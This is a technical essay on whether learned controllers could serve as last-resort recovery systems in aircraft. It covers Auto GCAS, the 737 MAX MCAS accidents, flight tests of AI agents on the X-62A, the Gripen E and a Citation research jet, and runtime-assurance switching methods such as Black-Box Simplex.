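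A learned manoeuvre loses most of this. Engineers can freeze the network's weights after training, so that the same readings always produce the same commands, but two almost identical situations may still lead to rolls in opposite directions. The Hürjet network rolls the aircraft upside down to get out of a steep climb. A pilot not expecting this could easily mistake it for a malfunction and interrupt a recovery that was working. The developers could let the network choose only which of a few recognisable manoeuvres to fly and when, but this would give up some of the freedom that was the reason for using learning.

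The trigger carries over better to a learned controller. Auto GCAS needs to predict where the recovery will take the aircraft, and a computer can simulate a frozen network flying the aircraft just as it simulates a fixed roll and pull. A controller trained to avoid the ground, such as the one the Hürjet engineers trained next, may keep the aircraft within the range where its equations of motion are accurate. If so, the computer could still calculate the last safe moment to start the recovery. A spin recovery is harder to predict because it lasts longer and begins beyond the stall, where the equations are least accurate. A 1.5-second margin would mean little if the prediction could be off by several seconds.

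Even with a perfect model, the system should wait until the last moment only if its recovery manoeuvre works the first time. If a network sometimes needs a second attempt, the system has to take over early enough to leave height for one, which causes more nuisance recoveries.

Auto GCAS also had a long test programme, with research lasting nearly three decades. According to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, flight tests on the F-16D chosen by the Air Force began in 2009. Air Combat Command reports 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures by the autumn of 2010. If these recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate was below about one in 560, with 95% confidence. This evidence is good but far from enough on its own. It carries more weight because the manoeuvre is simple. If a recovery works from dives of 30 and 40 degrees at the same speed, engineers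 have physical reasons to expect it to work from 35 degrees. A network may behave differently between tested conditions, so the same number of flights would support a weaker conclusion.

A learned recovery could go through an equally long programme, but its developers would have to decide how much to repeat each time they retrained the network. The tests would also be harder. A Navy programme manager told Defense Daily that ground collision avoidance is expensive to test "because how do you test that you didn't fly into the ground". Testers can raise the terrain in the computer's map, so that the aircraft avoids an imaginary hill while still thousands of feet above the real ground. But a spin recovery has to be tested in a real spin, and if the network fails, the pilot has to recover by other means or eject.

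ASTM would not accept a learned manoeuvre as the recovery without further evidence. It defines a system's coverage as the set of states in which engineers have assured both the monitor and the recovery at the design stage. If they have not assured the learned manoeuvre in any state, the coverage is empty, however good the monitor is.

### MCAS: a false trigger that kept coming back

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), that moved a control surface against the pilots' wishes, with very different results from Auto GCAS. MCAS was conventional software, with rules written by engineers rather than learned from data. It was meant to improve the aircraft's handling at high angles of attack with the flaps up and the autopilot off. When the measured angle became too high, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at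 the tail, to push the nose down. Unlike Auto GCAS, it did not take over the whole aircraft, and the pilots could still use their control columns. But if the stabiliser moves far enough, it can overcome the elevators, which the columns control.

On 29 October 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee (2019) found that a replacement angle-of-attack sensor on the left side read 21 degrees too high. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two such sensors on each flight, and the false reading made it push the nose down although the aircraft was nowhere near a stall.

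The aircraft could have survived a single MCAS activation. MCAS could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at 0.27 degrees per second, so a full movement took about nine seconds. The pilots could stop it and trim the nose back up with a thumb switch on the control column. But five seconds after they released the switch, MCAS could activate again, and the sensor reading was still wrong. The captain countered it more than 20 times. If a pilot reverses only 2 degrees of each 2.5-degree movement, five cycles leave the stabiliser as far out of place as one full uncorrected movement. Near the end the captain handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived.

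Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (2022) named repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, triggered by a false angle-of-attack reading, as the most probable cause. Shortly after takeoff the left sensor read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that the false reading had set off MCAS, but it disputed the Ethiopian account of why the sensor failed and argued that the report included too little about the crew's performance.

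The two accidents were false takeovers, in which an automatic function acted when the pilots would have coped without it. The fault lay in the requirements for MCAS, which let one sensor trigger it repeatedly. MCAS responded to its input as specified, so better verification of the code against those requirements would not have prevented the accidents. A learned recovery with the same trigger would have the same fault even if the network flew perfectly. Waiting for several alarms in a row would not have helped either, because a sensor stuck 21 degrees too high is wrong every time. The ADAM-DMS monitor takes all six of its inputs from one inertial unit, so a flying version would need another source to check them against.

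The pilots' means of regaining control were also weaker than they seemed. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the stabiliser from trimming nose-down, but MCAS bypassed this protection while it was active. Two switches on the centre console cut off the electric trim, and the crew flying the same Lion Air aircraft the day before had used them to survive the same fault. But the flight manuals did not describe MCAS, an omission the Indonesian investigators listed as a contributing factor. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement. According to the US safety board's 2019 recommendations, the simulator tests behind this assumption left out the other alarms that a faulty sensor sets off, including a stall warning that shakes the column.

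The Ethiopian crew did use the cut-off switches, but by then the aircraft was out of trim and flying fast, and they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They apparently switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. An off switch is therefore not enough if the function can first put the aircraft in a state that the pilot cannot correct. The function should stop when the pilot reacts instinctively, stay stopped, and leave the aircraft controllable. Auto GCAS's top requirements include interruption and controllability, although an unconscious pilot cannot interrupt it.

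Before the Federal Aviation Administration let the 737 MAX fly again in 2020, it required Boeing to limit MCAS to one activation per high-angle event and to keep its input small enough for the pilots to overcome with the column. The new software also compares the two sensors and disables MCAS for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. Comparing two sensors doesn't identify the faulty one, so the only safe response is to switch off MCAS, which the 737 MAX can do without for one flight.

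A spin recovery could not simply copy this rule. In a spin, the aircraft rolls and yaws while the air meets the nose from one side, so two healthy sensors on opposite sides of the fuselage can give readings many degrees apart. The check that would have saved both airliners could then block the takeover during a spin, the only situation the recovery is meant for. The designers would have to use other evidence, such as measured rotation rates and loss of height, to tell a broken sensor from a real spin, and test that distinction as thoroughly as the recovery itself.

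## Learned controllers that have flown real aircraft

Learned controllers built for tasks other than recovery have flown on crewed aircraft. They have fought mock dogfights in a modified F-16, flown long-range combat exercises in a Swedish Gripen, and pitched and rolled a Cessna business jet on command. In each case, a pilot on board could take back control. The three programmes gave their controllers different kinds of control over the aircraft, which affects how much we can learn from the flights about learned recovery.

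### The levels of command

Flight control works in layers. A decision about where to go becomes a heading, height and speed, then a load factor and roll rate, and finally control surface deflections. A learned controller can replace only the upper layers and send targets to a conventional inner loop, or it can replace all the layers and command the surfaces directly.

| What the learned controller sets | What conventional control still does | Can the controller ask for opposite rudder in a spin? |
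|---|---|---|
| Heading, height and speed | Chooses the bank and load factor, then the deflections | No |
| Load factor and roll rate | Chooses all the deflections, including the rudder's | No |
| Surface deflections | Drives each surface to its commanded position | Yes |

An inner loop can protect the aircraft from a bad command. Lift grows with the square of speed, so the highest load factor the wing can produce is

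$$n_{\max}=\left(\frac{V}{V_s}\right)^2$$

where $V$ is the speed and $V_s$ is the stalling speed in level flight. An aircraft that stalls at 130 knots can pull at most 2.25 g at 195 knots. If a learned controller asks for 4 g at that speed, an inner loop that limits the angle of attack delivers about 2.25 g and goes no further. A controller that moves the elevator itself can pull the wing straight through the stall.

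Once the aircraft has stalled, the inner loop hinders recovery. Raising the nose now reduces load factor, so a loop that raises the nose to gain load factor keeps raising it. In a spin, a command for zero roll rate makes the loop deflect the ailerons against the roll, which can make the spin worse. A controller that can set only load factor and roll rate also cannot command opposite rudder. A learned spin-recovery controller therefore has to command the control surfaces directly or almost directly, without the loop's protection.

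Zhao and colleagues' quadcopter network performed better with a conventional inner loop than without one. This may not hold for fixed-wing aircraft, because a quadcopter's rotors keep much of their effectiveness in a tumble, while ailerons may not after the wing stalls.

### Dogfights and interceptions in modified F-16s

DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, flew learned controllers, which it calls agents, on a fighter in its Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme. The test aircraft was the X-62A VISTA, a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. According to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), developers loaded the agents into the aircraft in early December 2022 and flew them over several days. AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, counts 12 flight tests that month, shared between DARPA's programme and one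 of AFRL's own.

By September 2023 DARPA's programme had made 21 test flights. Edwards Air Force Base reports that the team started with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to what DefenseScoop (2024) calls "nose-to-nose" dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Two pilots in the X-62A monitored its systems and switched between agents. They never had to take over the flying, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). Officials would not say how often the agents won.

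Twenty-one flights without a takeover is a good result, but the pilots tried out several agents over the series, and the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, nearly 5,000 per flight on average. Any single combination of agent and software therefore flew far fewer than 21 times.

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), an add-on program on the X-62A requests a load factor and a roll rate. A Lockheed Martin module converts the load factor into a pitch rate, and lower layers of the aircraft's software work out the elevator, aileron and rudder deflections. In *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024), a neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A with the same two commands plus the throttle. The agents in the dogfights probably gave commands at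 this level too, which would mean that a conventional inner loop moved the control surfaces throughout.

Singletary and colleagues used the interface to test a program that limits what the pilot can do. In September 2024 a human pilot made five flights and deliberately tried to break limits on load factor, height and position. The program, called Guardrails, kept the aircraft within them in all 14 tests, apart from brief overshoots of a fraction of a g. Instead of switching between two controllers, it mixes their commands:

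$$u=(1-\lambda)\,u_p+\lambda\,u_b,\qquad \lambda=e^{-\beta h}$$

Here $u_p$ is the pilot's command and $u_b$ is that of a fixed backup manoeuvre, a level turn through 180 degrees. The program simulates that turn from the present state, and $h$ is the smallest safety margin during the turn. The constant $\beta$ sets how early the program intervenes. With $\beta=1$, the backup supplies 5% of the command at a margin of 3, 37% at a margin of 1, and all of it at zero, so the pilot feels gradual resistance rather than a sudden loss of control.

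Guardrails is also intended to supervise a learned agent in the same way, but these flights tested it only with a human. It would also be of little use in an upset, because its model of the aircraft assumes an angle of attack of zero. That is accurate enough in a level turn, but it means the model cannot represent a stall. Mixing commands could also prevent a spin recovery. If the conventional law raises the elevator and the recovery controller lowers it by the same amount, an equal mix leaves it centered, and the wings may stay stalled.

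Agents have continued to fly the X-62A. In May 2024 one flew the US Air Force secretary, Frank Kendall, through parts of a dogfight against a simulated threat. According to FlightGlobal, a safety pilot sat in the back, as on every autonomous flight of this aircraft, and neither man touched the controls. An agent later used readings from an infrared sensor to intercept a crewed T-38 trainer. El Cronista's *US Armed Forces adapted the X-62A fighter jet with AI* dates this to April 2026, and Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) puts the total at 27 interceptions in eight flights.

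The Air Force and DARPA are now converting ordinary F-16s for the same purpose in a programme called VENOM. According to Stassis (2026), in *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s*, the first converted aircraft began flying in June 2026 so the team could check the new equipment, and an agent controlled one in flight about a month later. The pilot stays in the cockpit and uses a switch to change between human and AI control. DARPA (2026) says the conversion left the jet's core software unchanged, so the agent most likely flies through the F-16's existing control laws and inherits their limits.

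All these F-16 flights followed the ordinary arrangement, with the pilot as both monitor and backup. The pilot handed control to the agent in normal flight and could take it back at any time. The flights are good evidence that an agent can fly demanding manoeuvres in a real fighter under those conditions. They do not test a learned controller as a last resort, because the agent never took over when conventional control was failing.

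### Centaur on the Gripen E

Between 28 May and 3 June 2025, Saab flew its Gripen E fighter three times with Centaur, an agent from the German defence company Helsing. According to Saab (2025), the aircraft gave control to Centaur, which flew the manoeuvres of a long-range missile engagement and cued the pilot to fire. On the third flight the opponent was a real Gripen D. TWZ's *Saab's Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) reports that the engineers varied the starting distance, speed and angle between the two aircraft, and in some runs cut off Centaur's data from outside command and control.

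Defence Industry Europe's *Helsing’s AI agent Centaur successfully tested on Saab Gripen E fighter* mentions a safety pilot on board who could take control if needed. The Gripen E has one seat, so this must have been the pilot who had handed over control. Neither TWZ's account of the flights nor Donald's (2025) *Sweden Demonstrates Artificial Intelligence in Gripen E Air Combat Trials* says whether he took it back.

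It is not entirely clear how much of the flying Centaur did. Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies* reports that the first two flights took place "via a simulator" and that on the third a pilot followed the agent's commands. If that is right, Centaur was advising a pilot, who could ignore a bad instruction. Saab says the aircraft handed over control to Centaur, and Donald and TWZ describe the flights the same way. The simulator may have supplied the opponent on the first two flights, since the real Gripen D appeared only on the third.

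Donald explains that the Gripen E's mission software is separate from its flight-critical software, so engineers can change the first without expensive new clearance tests of the second. Centaur is on the mission side, so it probably sends targets to the conventional flight control law, which still moves the control surfaces. This separation helps explain how Saab went from starting pre-flight testing to the first flight in about six months.

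This separation would prevent a learned controller on the mission side from taking over when the flight control law can no longer control the aircraft, because the controller can act only through that law. To take over in a spin, the controller would have to be part of the flight-critical software and go through the clearance tests that Centaur did not have to go through.

Antoine Bordes, a vice-president at Helsing, told reporters that Centaur had gained the equivalent of about 50 years of a pilot's experience in a few hours of simulation. The training covered tactics in normal flight, where simulators predict the aircraft's motion well. The same amount of simulated training in spins would be less useful, because simulators predict that motion less accurately.

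Saab has since flown its own agents on the Gripen E, again in long-range combat scenarios and after training in simulation. The November 2026 reports, Halldale Group's *AI Agent Flies Fighter in Combat Trials* and Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*, do not include the number of flights or pilot takeovers. As with the X-62A, the pilot had final authority over Centaur and the conventional control law probably stayed in place, so the Gripen flights do not test a learned controller as the last resort either.

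### A Cessna controller that learns in flight

The third aircraft is a Cessna Citation II, a small business jet that Delft University of Technology and the Netherlands Aerospace Centre operate for research. In *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws*, Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024) gave it a learned controller that moves the elevator, ailerons and rudder to follow a commanded rate of pitch or roll. Servo loops still drive each surface to the position the controller specifies, but no conventional control law determines that position.

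This controller does not use a neural network and had no training before the flight. It started without any knowledge of the aircraft and learned in the air, using a method called incremental approximate dynamic programming. The first step is to estimate how recent movements of the surfaces have changed the aircraft's motion:

$$\Delta x_{t+1}\approx F_t\,\Delta x_t+G_t\,\Delta\delta_t$$

Here $x$ is the aircraft's state, $\delta$ is the set of surface deflections, and $\Delta$ means the change from one time step to the next. $F_t$ and $G_t$ are tables of numbers that the computer re-estimates 1,000 times a second, giving more weight to recent measurements. The controller also estimates the long-run cost of being in a given state:

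$$V_t=c_t+\gamma V_{t+1}$$

The immediate cost $c_t$ combines the squared tracking error with a penalty on large deflections, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below one. The computer updates the cost estimate 20 times a second. At every step, the controller then chooses the change in deflection that minimizes the predicted cost.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that one degree of elevator has recently changed the pitch rate by 0.5 degrees per second, and the aircraft is pitching one degree per second too slowly. The controller adds a little under two degrees of elevator, because large deflections are penalized. If lowering the flaps reduces the elevator's effect to 0.4 degrees per second, the controller updates its estimate without needing any input about the flaps, and adds up to 2.5 degrees for the same error.

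The Citation controller partly answers the NASA report's objection that systems trained on emergencies learn only the ones in their training. It learns how the aircraft is responding at the moment, so it does not need earlier training on an emergency. However, engineers have no finished controller to examine before the flight, so they have to assure the learning process instead, including how it handles misleading data.

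Konatala and colleagues report that the controller learned to follow the commands, kept learning stably and adapted when the crew changed the aircraft's configuration, although some trials ran into difficulties. In these gentle tests, a computer generated the commands, only one axis was active at a time while the other surfaces stayed trimmed, and the engineers chose manoeuvres that kept the airspeed nearly constant.

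*Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control* (Konatala, Müller and colleagues, 2024), from the same programme, lists 15 requirements and marks 11 as checked. The other four are learning in turbulence and wind, the size and speed of the response, handling qualities, and tolerance of an engine failure. The lack of an engine-failure check is a serious gap, because the method's main attraction is that it could adapt to a failure. The team tested this indirectly by lowering the flaps or landing gear, which also changes how the aircraft flies, but these changes are milder than real damage.

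The team first tested the controller on a simulated Citation, then converted it to the code it would use in flight and repeated the tests on real-time hardware. Next they connected it to the real aircraft on the ground and sent dummy commands to the actuators. In the air, engineers could watch the controller's critical data live. The Citation's yoke and pedals connect mechanically to the control surfaces, and clutches join the autopilot's motors to the same cables, so the pilots could probably regain control by disengaging the motors.

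Of the three programmes, this one comes closest to a learned recovery in what the controller commands, but it is as far as the others from the reversed arrangement in how the controller received authority. The crew gave the controller a healthy aircraft in calm flight, with pilots ready to take over. A controller that began learning only after a takeover would also lose height while it learned. In the simulated F-18 spin, the aircraft loses 208 feet each second, and the controller has to move the surfaces before it can learn what they do. Starting to learn earlier would not remove the problem, because what the controller learned about the ailerons in level flight could be wrong in the spin.

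### What a safety pilot makes it possible to test

A safety pilot monitors the learned controller and serves as its backup. This works only if the pilot notices a failure in time and can still recover the aircraft from the state the controller has left it in, so test engineers plan for the delay before the pilot takes over. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network* (2022) analyses a planned test in which a neural network would fly in formation behind another aircraft. The plan kept the two aircraft far enough apart for a safety pilot in either one to recover if the test broke a safety boundary. The team would also plan and simulate every scenario before the flight. The Guardrails tests on the X-62A used height in a similar way, with an imaginary floor at 18,700 feet.

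For a learned spin recovery, these precautions conflict with the purpose of the test. A careful team will let the learned controller act only in states from which the safety pilot can recover the aircraft, with a margin for the pilot's delay. The test therefore excludes the states from which the pilot cannot recover, which are the only ones where the controller is the last resort.

Part of the conflict goes away if the two cases differ only in height. Suppose the pilot needs 6,000 feet to recover from a spin and waits ten seconds before deciding the network has failed. If the aircraft descends at 208 feet per second, the test has to start about 8,100 feet above the lowest safe height. If the network consistently recovers within 4,000 feet, engineers can reasonably infer that it would also have saved the aircraft from 5,000 feet above that height, where the pilot would have been too late.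 The denser air lower down would not change the spin completely.

The team cannot make this inference for a spin that the pilot could not stop from any height. The learned controller would have to stop such a spin on the first attempt, or the aircraft would need another means of recovery. Test aircraft can carry a tail parachute that the pilot releases to stop the rotation, which lets the team safely test more states. Otherwise, the first full trials would have to use an aircraft with nobody on board.

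## Deciding when to switch, and when to switch back

A takeover can come too early or too late, and a simple dive shows how little time can lie between the two. Suppose an aircraft dives at an angle $\gamma$ and a constant speed $V$, and a controller pulls out with the wings level at a constant load factor $n$. The aircraft descends at $V\sin\gamma$ while its flight path turns upwards at $(g/V)(n-\cos\gamma)$. Dividing the rate of descent by the rate of turn and integrating until the flight path is level gives the height that the pull-out costs:

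$$h=\frac{V^2}{g}\ln\frac{n-\cos\gamma}{n-1}$$

In a 45-degree dive at 150 metres per second, a conventional control law limited to 2.5 g loses about 409 metres of height while pulling out. A 4 g pull-out, used here to represent the learned manoeuvre, loses about 214 metres. If the aircraft takes one second to reach the full load factor after the decision to pull out, it falls another 106 metres, so the two manoeuvres need about 515 and 320 metres. A takeover is both necessary and useful only between those heights, because conventional control can still recover the aircraft above 515 metres and neither controller can below 320. The aircraft falls through that range in about 1.8 seconds.

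The monitor has to locate this band with imperfect sensors. If its height reading may be off by 30 metres, the reading must be at least 30 metres below the top of the band to guarantee that conventional control cannot cope, and at least 30 metres above the bottom to guarantee that the learned controller still can. Errors in the dive angle also narrow the band from both sides. The table adds one source of trouble per row, and the last row uses the average wait for five consecutive alarms in the quadcopter example.

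| Source of trouble added | Conventional control certainly too late below | Learned controller certainly in time above | Window |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the one-second delay | 515 m | 320 m | 1.8 s |
| Dive angle uncertain by 2° | 480 m | 341 m | 1.3 s |
| Height uncertain by 30 m | 450 m | 371 m | 0.7 s |
| 0.55 s to confirm the alarm | 450 m | 431 m | 0.2 s |

Another fifth of a second would close the window, and the designer would have to accept either some needless takeovers or some late ones. Needless takeovers are better in this dive because the learned controller can also recover from any greater height. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that evaluations report latency, false alarms, margins and recovery success. In the dive, all four measures depend on the same 195 metres, so a good figure for one means little without the others.

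The calculation leaves out several factors. A real aircraft gains speed in a dive, and the height needed to pull out grows with the square of speed, so 5% more speed requires about 10% more height. The load factor builds up gradually, and the ground is rarely flat. The wing can produce 4 g at 150 metres per second only if the aircraft's stalling speed in level flight is 75 metres per second or less. An engineer could also eliminate the window without a learned controller by raising the conventional law's limit to 4 g.

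The calculation also assumes that the aircraft holds its dive until the takeover. If conventional control starts a 2.5 g pull-out immediately, the dive becomes shallower while the monitor is still gathering evidence. The learned controller's spare height then initially shrinks at 48 metres per second instead of 106, which more than doubles the time for a decision. In a spin, this would help only if the conventional response did not make the rotation worse.

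### Ways to set the trigger

When the learned controller is the backup, the trigger for switching to it needs to test both whether conventional control can still recover the aircraft and whether the learned controller can. *Runtime Monitoring of Flight Control with Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion* (Hofsäß and Holzapfel, 2024) gives a reason to include the second test even when the aircraft is already in trouble. It studies the usual arrangement, in which the backup provides only degraded control, so engaging it adds a risk of its own. If a gust pushes the aircraft outside the backup's safe envelope while the main controller is working properly, the monitor leaves the main controller in charge.

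The same reasoning applies to a learned reserve. The system should switch to it when it is more likely than conventional control to save the aircraft. If the learned controller has a 60% chance of recovering from the present state, the system should switch when conventional control has a 10% chance but not when it has a 70% chance, however alarming the state looks. Engineers can estimate these chances in several ways.

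Engineers can work out the recoverable regions before the flight. For the dive, the formula gives the region, and the monitor only has to compare numbers. For a spin, engineers would simulate recoveries from a grid of starting states and store the outcomes. Each state has nine variables: height, airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, bank, pitch and three rates of rotation. With 20 values of each, the grid has 512 billion states, so engineers have to use a coarser grid or leave variables out.

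A stored region is also correct only for the simulated conditions, such as weight and balance. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes a way to reduce this problem. Engineers identify the regions during design, and the computer adapts them to current conditions during operation. The method also allows several backup controllers and picks the one that recovers fastest among those that can handle the state.

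The monitor checks only at intervals, so designers shrink the region slightly in case the aircraft leaves it between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes the usual margin as the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the time between checks. At ten checks per second, the diving aircraft needs a margin of about 11 metres. In the reversed arrangement, shrinking the region of conventional control causes needless takeovers, so the margin uses up part of the same narrow window.

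The computer can instead predict the recovery in flight, as Auto GCAS does. This avoids the huge grid, but the prediction must run to the end of the recovery. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows why with a three-state machine. The untrusted controller moves it from a safe state to one that breaks no rule but from which both controllers lead to disaster. A monitor that checks one step ahead finds no violation and allows the move. Checking a larger fixed number of steps ahead fails in the same way when the path to disaster is longer. In the dive, a monitor that looks two seconds ahead along the present path triggers 212 metres above the ground, but the 4 g pull-out needs 214 metres even with no delay.

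Miller and colleagues also trained a network to do the switching. They rewarded it for every step in which the untrusted controller was in charge and set the penalty for breaking a safety rule at

$$-\frac{r_{\max}}{\beta^{N}(1-\beta)}$$

Here $r_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step, $\beta$ is the discount factor and $N$ is the number of steps in the longest run. With their discount factor of 0.995, a reward of 1 per step and 400 steps, the penalty is about 1,485. Discounting reduces it to 200 by the end of a run, which is the most a run of any length could earn. A policy that ever breaks the rule therefore gets a negative total, which a safe policy cannot get. This fixes the weakness in the Hürjet's training, where a quick recovery could be worth a small risk of breaking the g limit.

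The proof applies to the best possible policy, though, which training may not find. If chance affects the outcome, the formula also divides the penalty by the probability of the least likely path. With a 1-in-100 event possible at each of 400 steps, the penalty could reach $10^{800}$, far too large for a computer's standard number format.

In a simulation of an aircraft following a leader among obstacles, the learned rule took under 4 milliseconds per decision. Simulating ahead took about 365 milliseconds, in which the diving aircraft would fall 39 metres, and calculating every state the aircraft might reach took about 185 milliseconds. The learned rule also left the untrusted controller in charge 86 to 89% of the time, against about 65% for the other methods, although it did worse than the reachable-state method on a vehicle with an obstacle in its path. Neither the learned rule nor the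 reachable-state method broke a safety rule in 100 random trials of each scenario. That puts each failure rate below about 3%, but this bound is far too weak for an aircraft and cannot show which method is safer.

All these triggers depend on a model of the aircraft, and that model is least accurate in a spin. Hofsäß and Holzapfel, in *Dynamic Response Monitoring of Flight Control with Incremental Nonlinear Dynamic Inversion*, suggest a way to rely less on the model. Their monitor compares the aircraft's response to a command with the range of responses that the requirements allow. It detects when the aircraft no longer does what the pilot commands but its state stays within the normal range, a form of loss of control that state limits miss.

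If the pilot commands a roll rate of 20 degrees per second, the slowest acceptable response might reach 7.9 after half a second and the fastest 14.3, so a reading of 2 indicates a failure. With a tenth of a second of lag in the actuators, a healthy but slow aircraft reaches only 6.6, which sets off a false alarm if the monitor ignores the lag. Hofsäß and Holzapfel therefore build the lag into the allowed range. They have demonstrated the method on a simulated vertical take-off aircraft in hover.

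This method is attractive for a learned recovery because the monitor requires only a description of how a healthy aircraft responds, which engineers know well. An aircraft whose ailerons have begun to roll it the wrong way will soon fall outside the range of healthy responses. The method can't show whether the learned controller will do better than the conventional one, so it covers only one of the two tests.

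### Whether the decision logic is any easier to assure

Fenn, Nicholson and colleagues (2023), in *Architecting Safer Autonomous Aviation Systems*, object that the switching logic has to work under uncertainty and may itself need machine learning. Assuring it could then be at least as hard as assuring the function it governs, even though engineers hope to avoid analysing a complicated controller by trusting something simpler beside it. The objection is especially strong here because the logic has to judge two controllers and cannot simply err towards caution.

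Fenn and colleagues also give a partial reply. If engineers can specify the decision precisely, they may be able to prove that even a neural network implements it correctly. A trigger has a yes-or-no output and perhaps a dozen inputs, so it is much better suited to such a proof than a controller that flies a whole manoeuvre. But the proof would only show that the network matches its specification. For the dive, the specification is the height formula. For a spin, someone would have to list the states from which conventional control cannot recover, and the proof would not reveal mistakes in that list.

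Designers can also confine a learned trigger with a plain rule, such as allowing a takeover only when the angle of attack exceeds 30 degrees and the aircraft is yawing faster than 40 degrees per second. As long as the sensors worked, the learned part could not cause a takeover in cruise or in a steep turn. Engineers would then need strong evidence for the rule but could accept weaker evidence about exactly when the learned trigger acts within those limits. I find this the most convincing of the replies because it protects the many flights in which nothing is wrong. However, the rule would also block takeovers in upsets that its author had not foreseen.

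Existing practice offers some support for developing a backup less rigorously than the main function. Civil aviation grades the rigour of development from A, the strictest, to E. Fenn and colleagues report that the guidance allows a level A main function to have a level C backup if the two are sufficiently independent. In that arrangement, however, the main function must detect its own failure and activate the backup. They also warn that the switching behaviour may itself be a safety property, and that developers might define it with too little rigour while building the learned function.

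### Black-Box Simplex

The method of storing a checked recovery path, which the opening section introduced, goes furthest in replacing trust in the backup with checks in flight. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, worked it out in full for two unverified controllers. An advanced controller pursues the mission, and a look-ahead controller produces recovery plans. The system always holds one plan in store and repeats four steps:

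1. The advanced controller proposes its next command.
2. The look-ahead controller builds a plan that begins with that command and continues with a recovery.
3. The decision module simulates the plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the stored plan stays.
4. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it. When only one command remains, the system repeats it indefinitely.

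A plan is permanently safe if the vehicle breaks no rule while following it and then repeating its last command forever, under any disturbance within the assumed limits. A car's plan might end with the car stopped at the side of the road. A fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight, so its plan might end in a circle that no other aircraft crosses.

Under the safety theorem, the vehicle never breaks a rule if it starts with a plan that is permanently safe from its starting state and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans. The proof is by induction. After the vehicle follows a safe plan for one step, the rest of the plan is still safe, and only another safe plan can replace it. This holds whatever the two controllers output. A decision module that rejected every proposal would also satisfy the theorem, but the vehicle would follow its starting plan forever. Mehmood and colleagues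 therefore prove separately that the advanced controller keeps full control if its commands are always recoverable and the other two components are as good as possible.

The researchers tested the method on groups of simulated F-16s flying at 807 feet per second. The aircraft start evenly spaced around a circle, and the advanced controller sends each one straight across, so they would all meet in the middle. Neural networks derived from ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, provide the recoveries. The researchers had reason to distrust these networks because they compress a table of hundreds of gigabytes and have mostly been analysed with two aircraft. The system chooses a new course of action every two seconds. The decision module accepts a plan only if no aircraft stalls or leaves the model's limits and all stay at least 1,500 feet apart. At the end of the plan, all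 must also be nearly level and have been moving apart for several seconds.

| Aircraft | Closest approach with the networks alone | Closest approach with Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 feet | 1,602 feet |
| 4 | 5,342 feet | 1,600 feet |
| 15 | unsafe | 1,500.5 feet |

With three aircraft, the networks alone violated even the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, the networks kept the aircraft safe but sent them on needlessly wide detours, while Black-Box Simplex let them stay closer to their direct routes. The fifteen aircraft flew in a pattern like a roundabout, which had not been programmed.

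The simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for each aircraft on a laptop. Checking a 60-second plan for fifteen aircraft one after another would take about 16 seconds, so a real system would need faster code or several processors. The aircraft keep following the stored plan if a check finishes late, so a delay is not dangerous. A wrong model would be dangerous, and the decision module in the F-16 study used a simulation without disturbances, so the guarantee covers only aircraft that behave exactly as simulated.

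### An aircraft that is already spinning

The theorem assumes that the vehicle starts with a permanently safe plan. The study's aircraft meet this assumption because they begin in level flight, far apart, and can safely fly in clockwise circles forever. An aircraft in a spin has no such plan, and under the study's rules it could never get one. The decision module rejects any plan that includes a stall, and a spinning aircraft is already stalled, so its every plan would begin in a stall.

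Starting the argument before the upset does not help. If the assumed disturbances include the gust that causes the spin, the stored plan must already cope with that gust, and finding such a plan is the problem the engineers set out to solve. If the assumed disturbances exclude the gust, the theorem no longer covers the aircraft once the gust has struck. The theorem needs only one checked plan for the present state. Miller and colleagues set a stricter condition for the method's safety, that the backup can recover from every safe state, and a spinning aircraft meets neither condition.

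Engineers could change the rules so that a plan may begin in a stall, as long as the aircraft stays above the ground, stays within its load limits, and ends in level flight. The learned controller could then propose a recovery from the spin, and the decision module would simulate it. If the recovery passed, the theorem would apply from that moment. The hard parts would be finding the first plan that passes and trusting the simulation.

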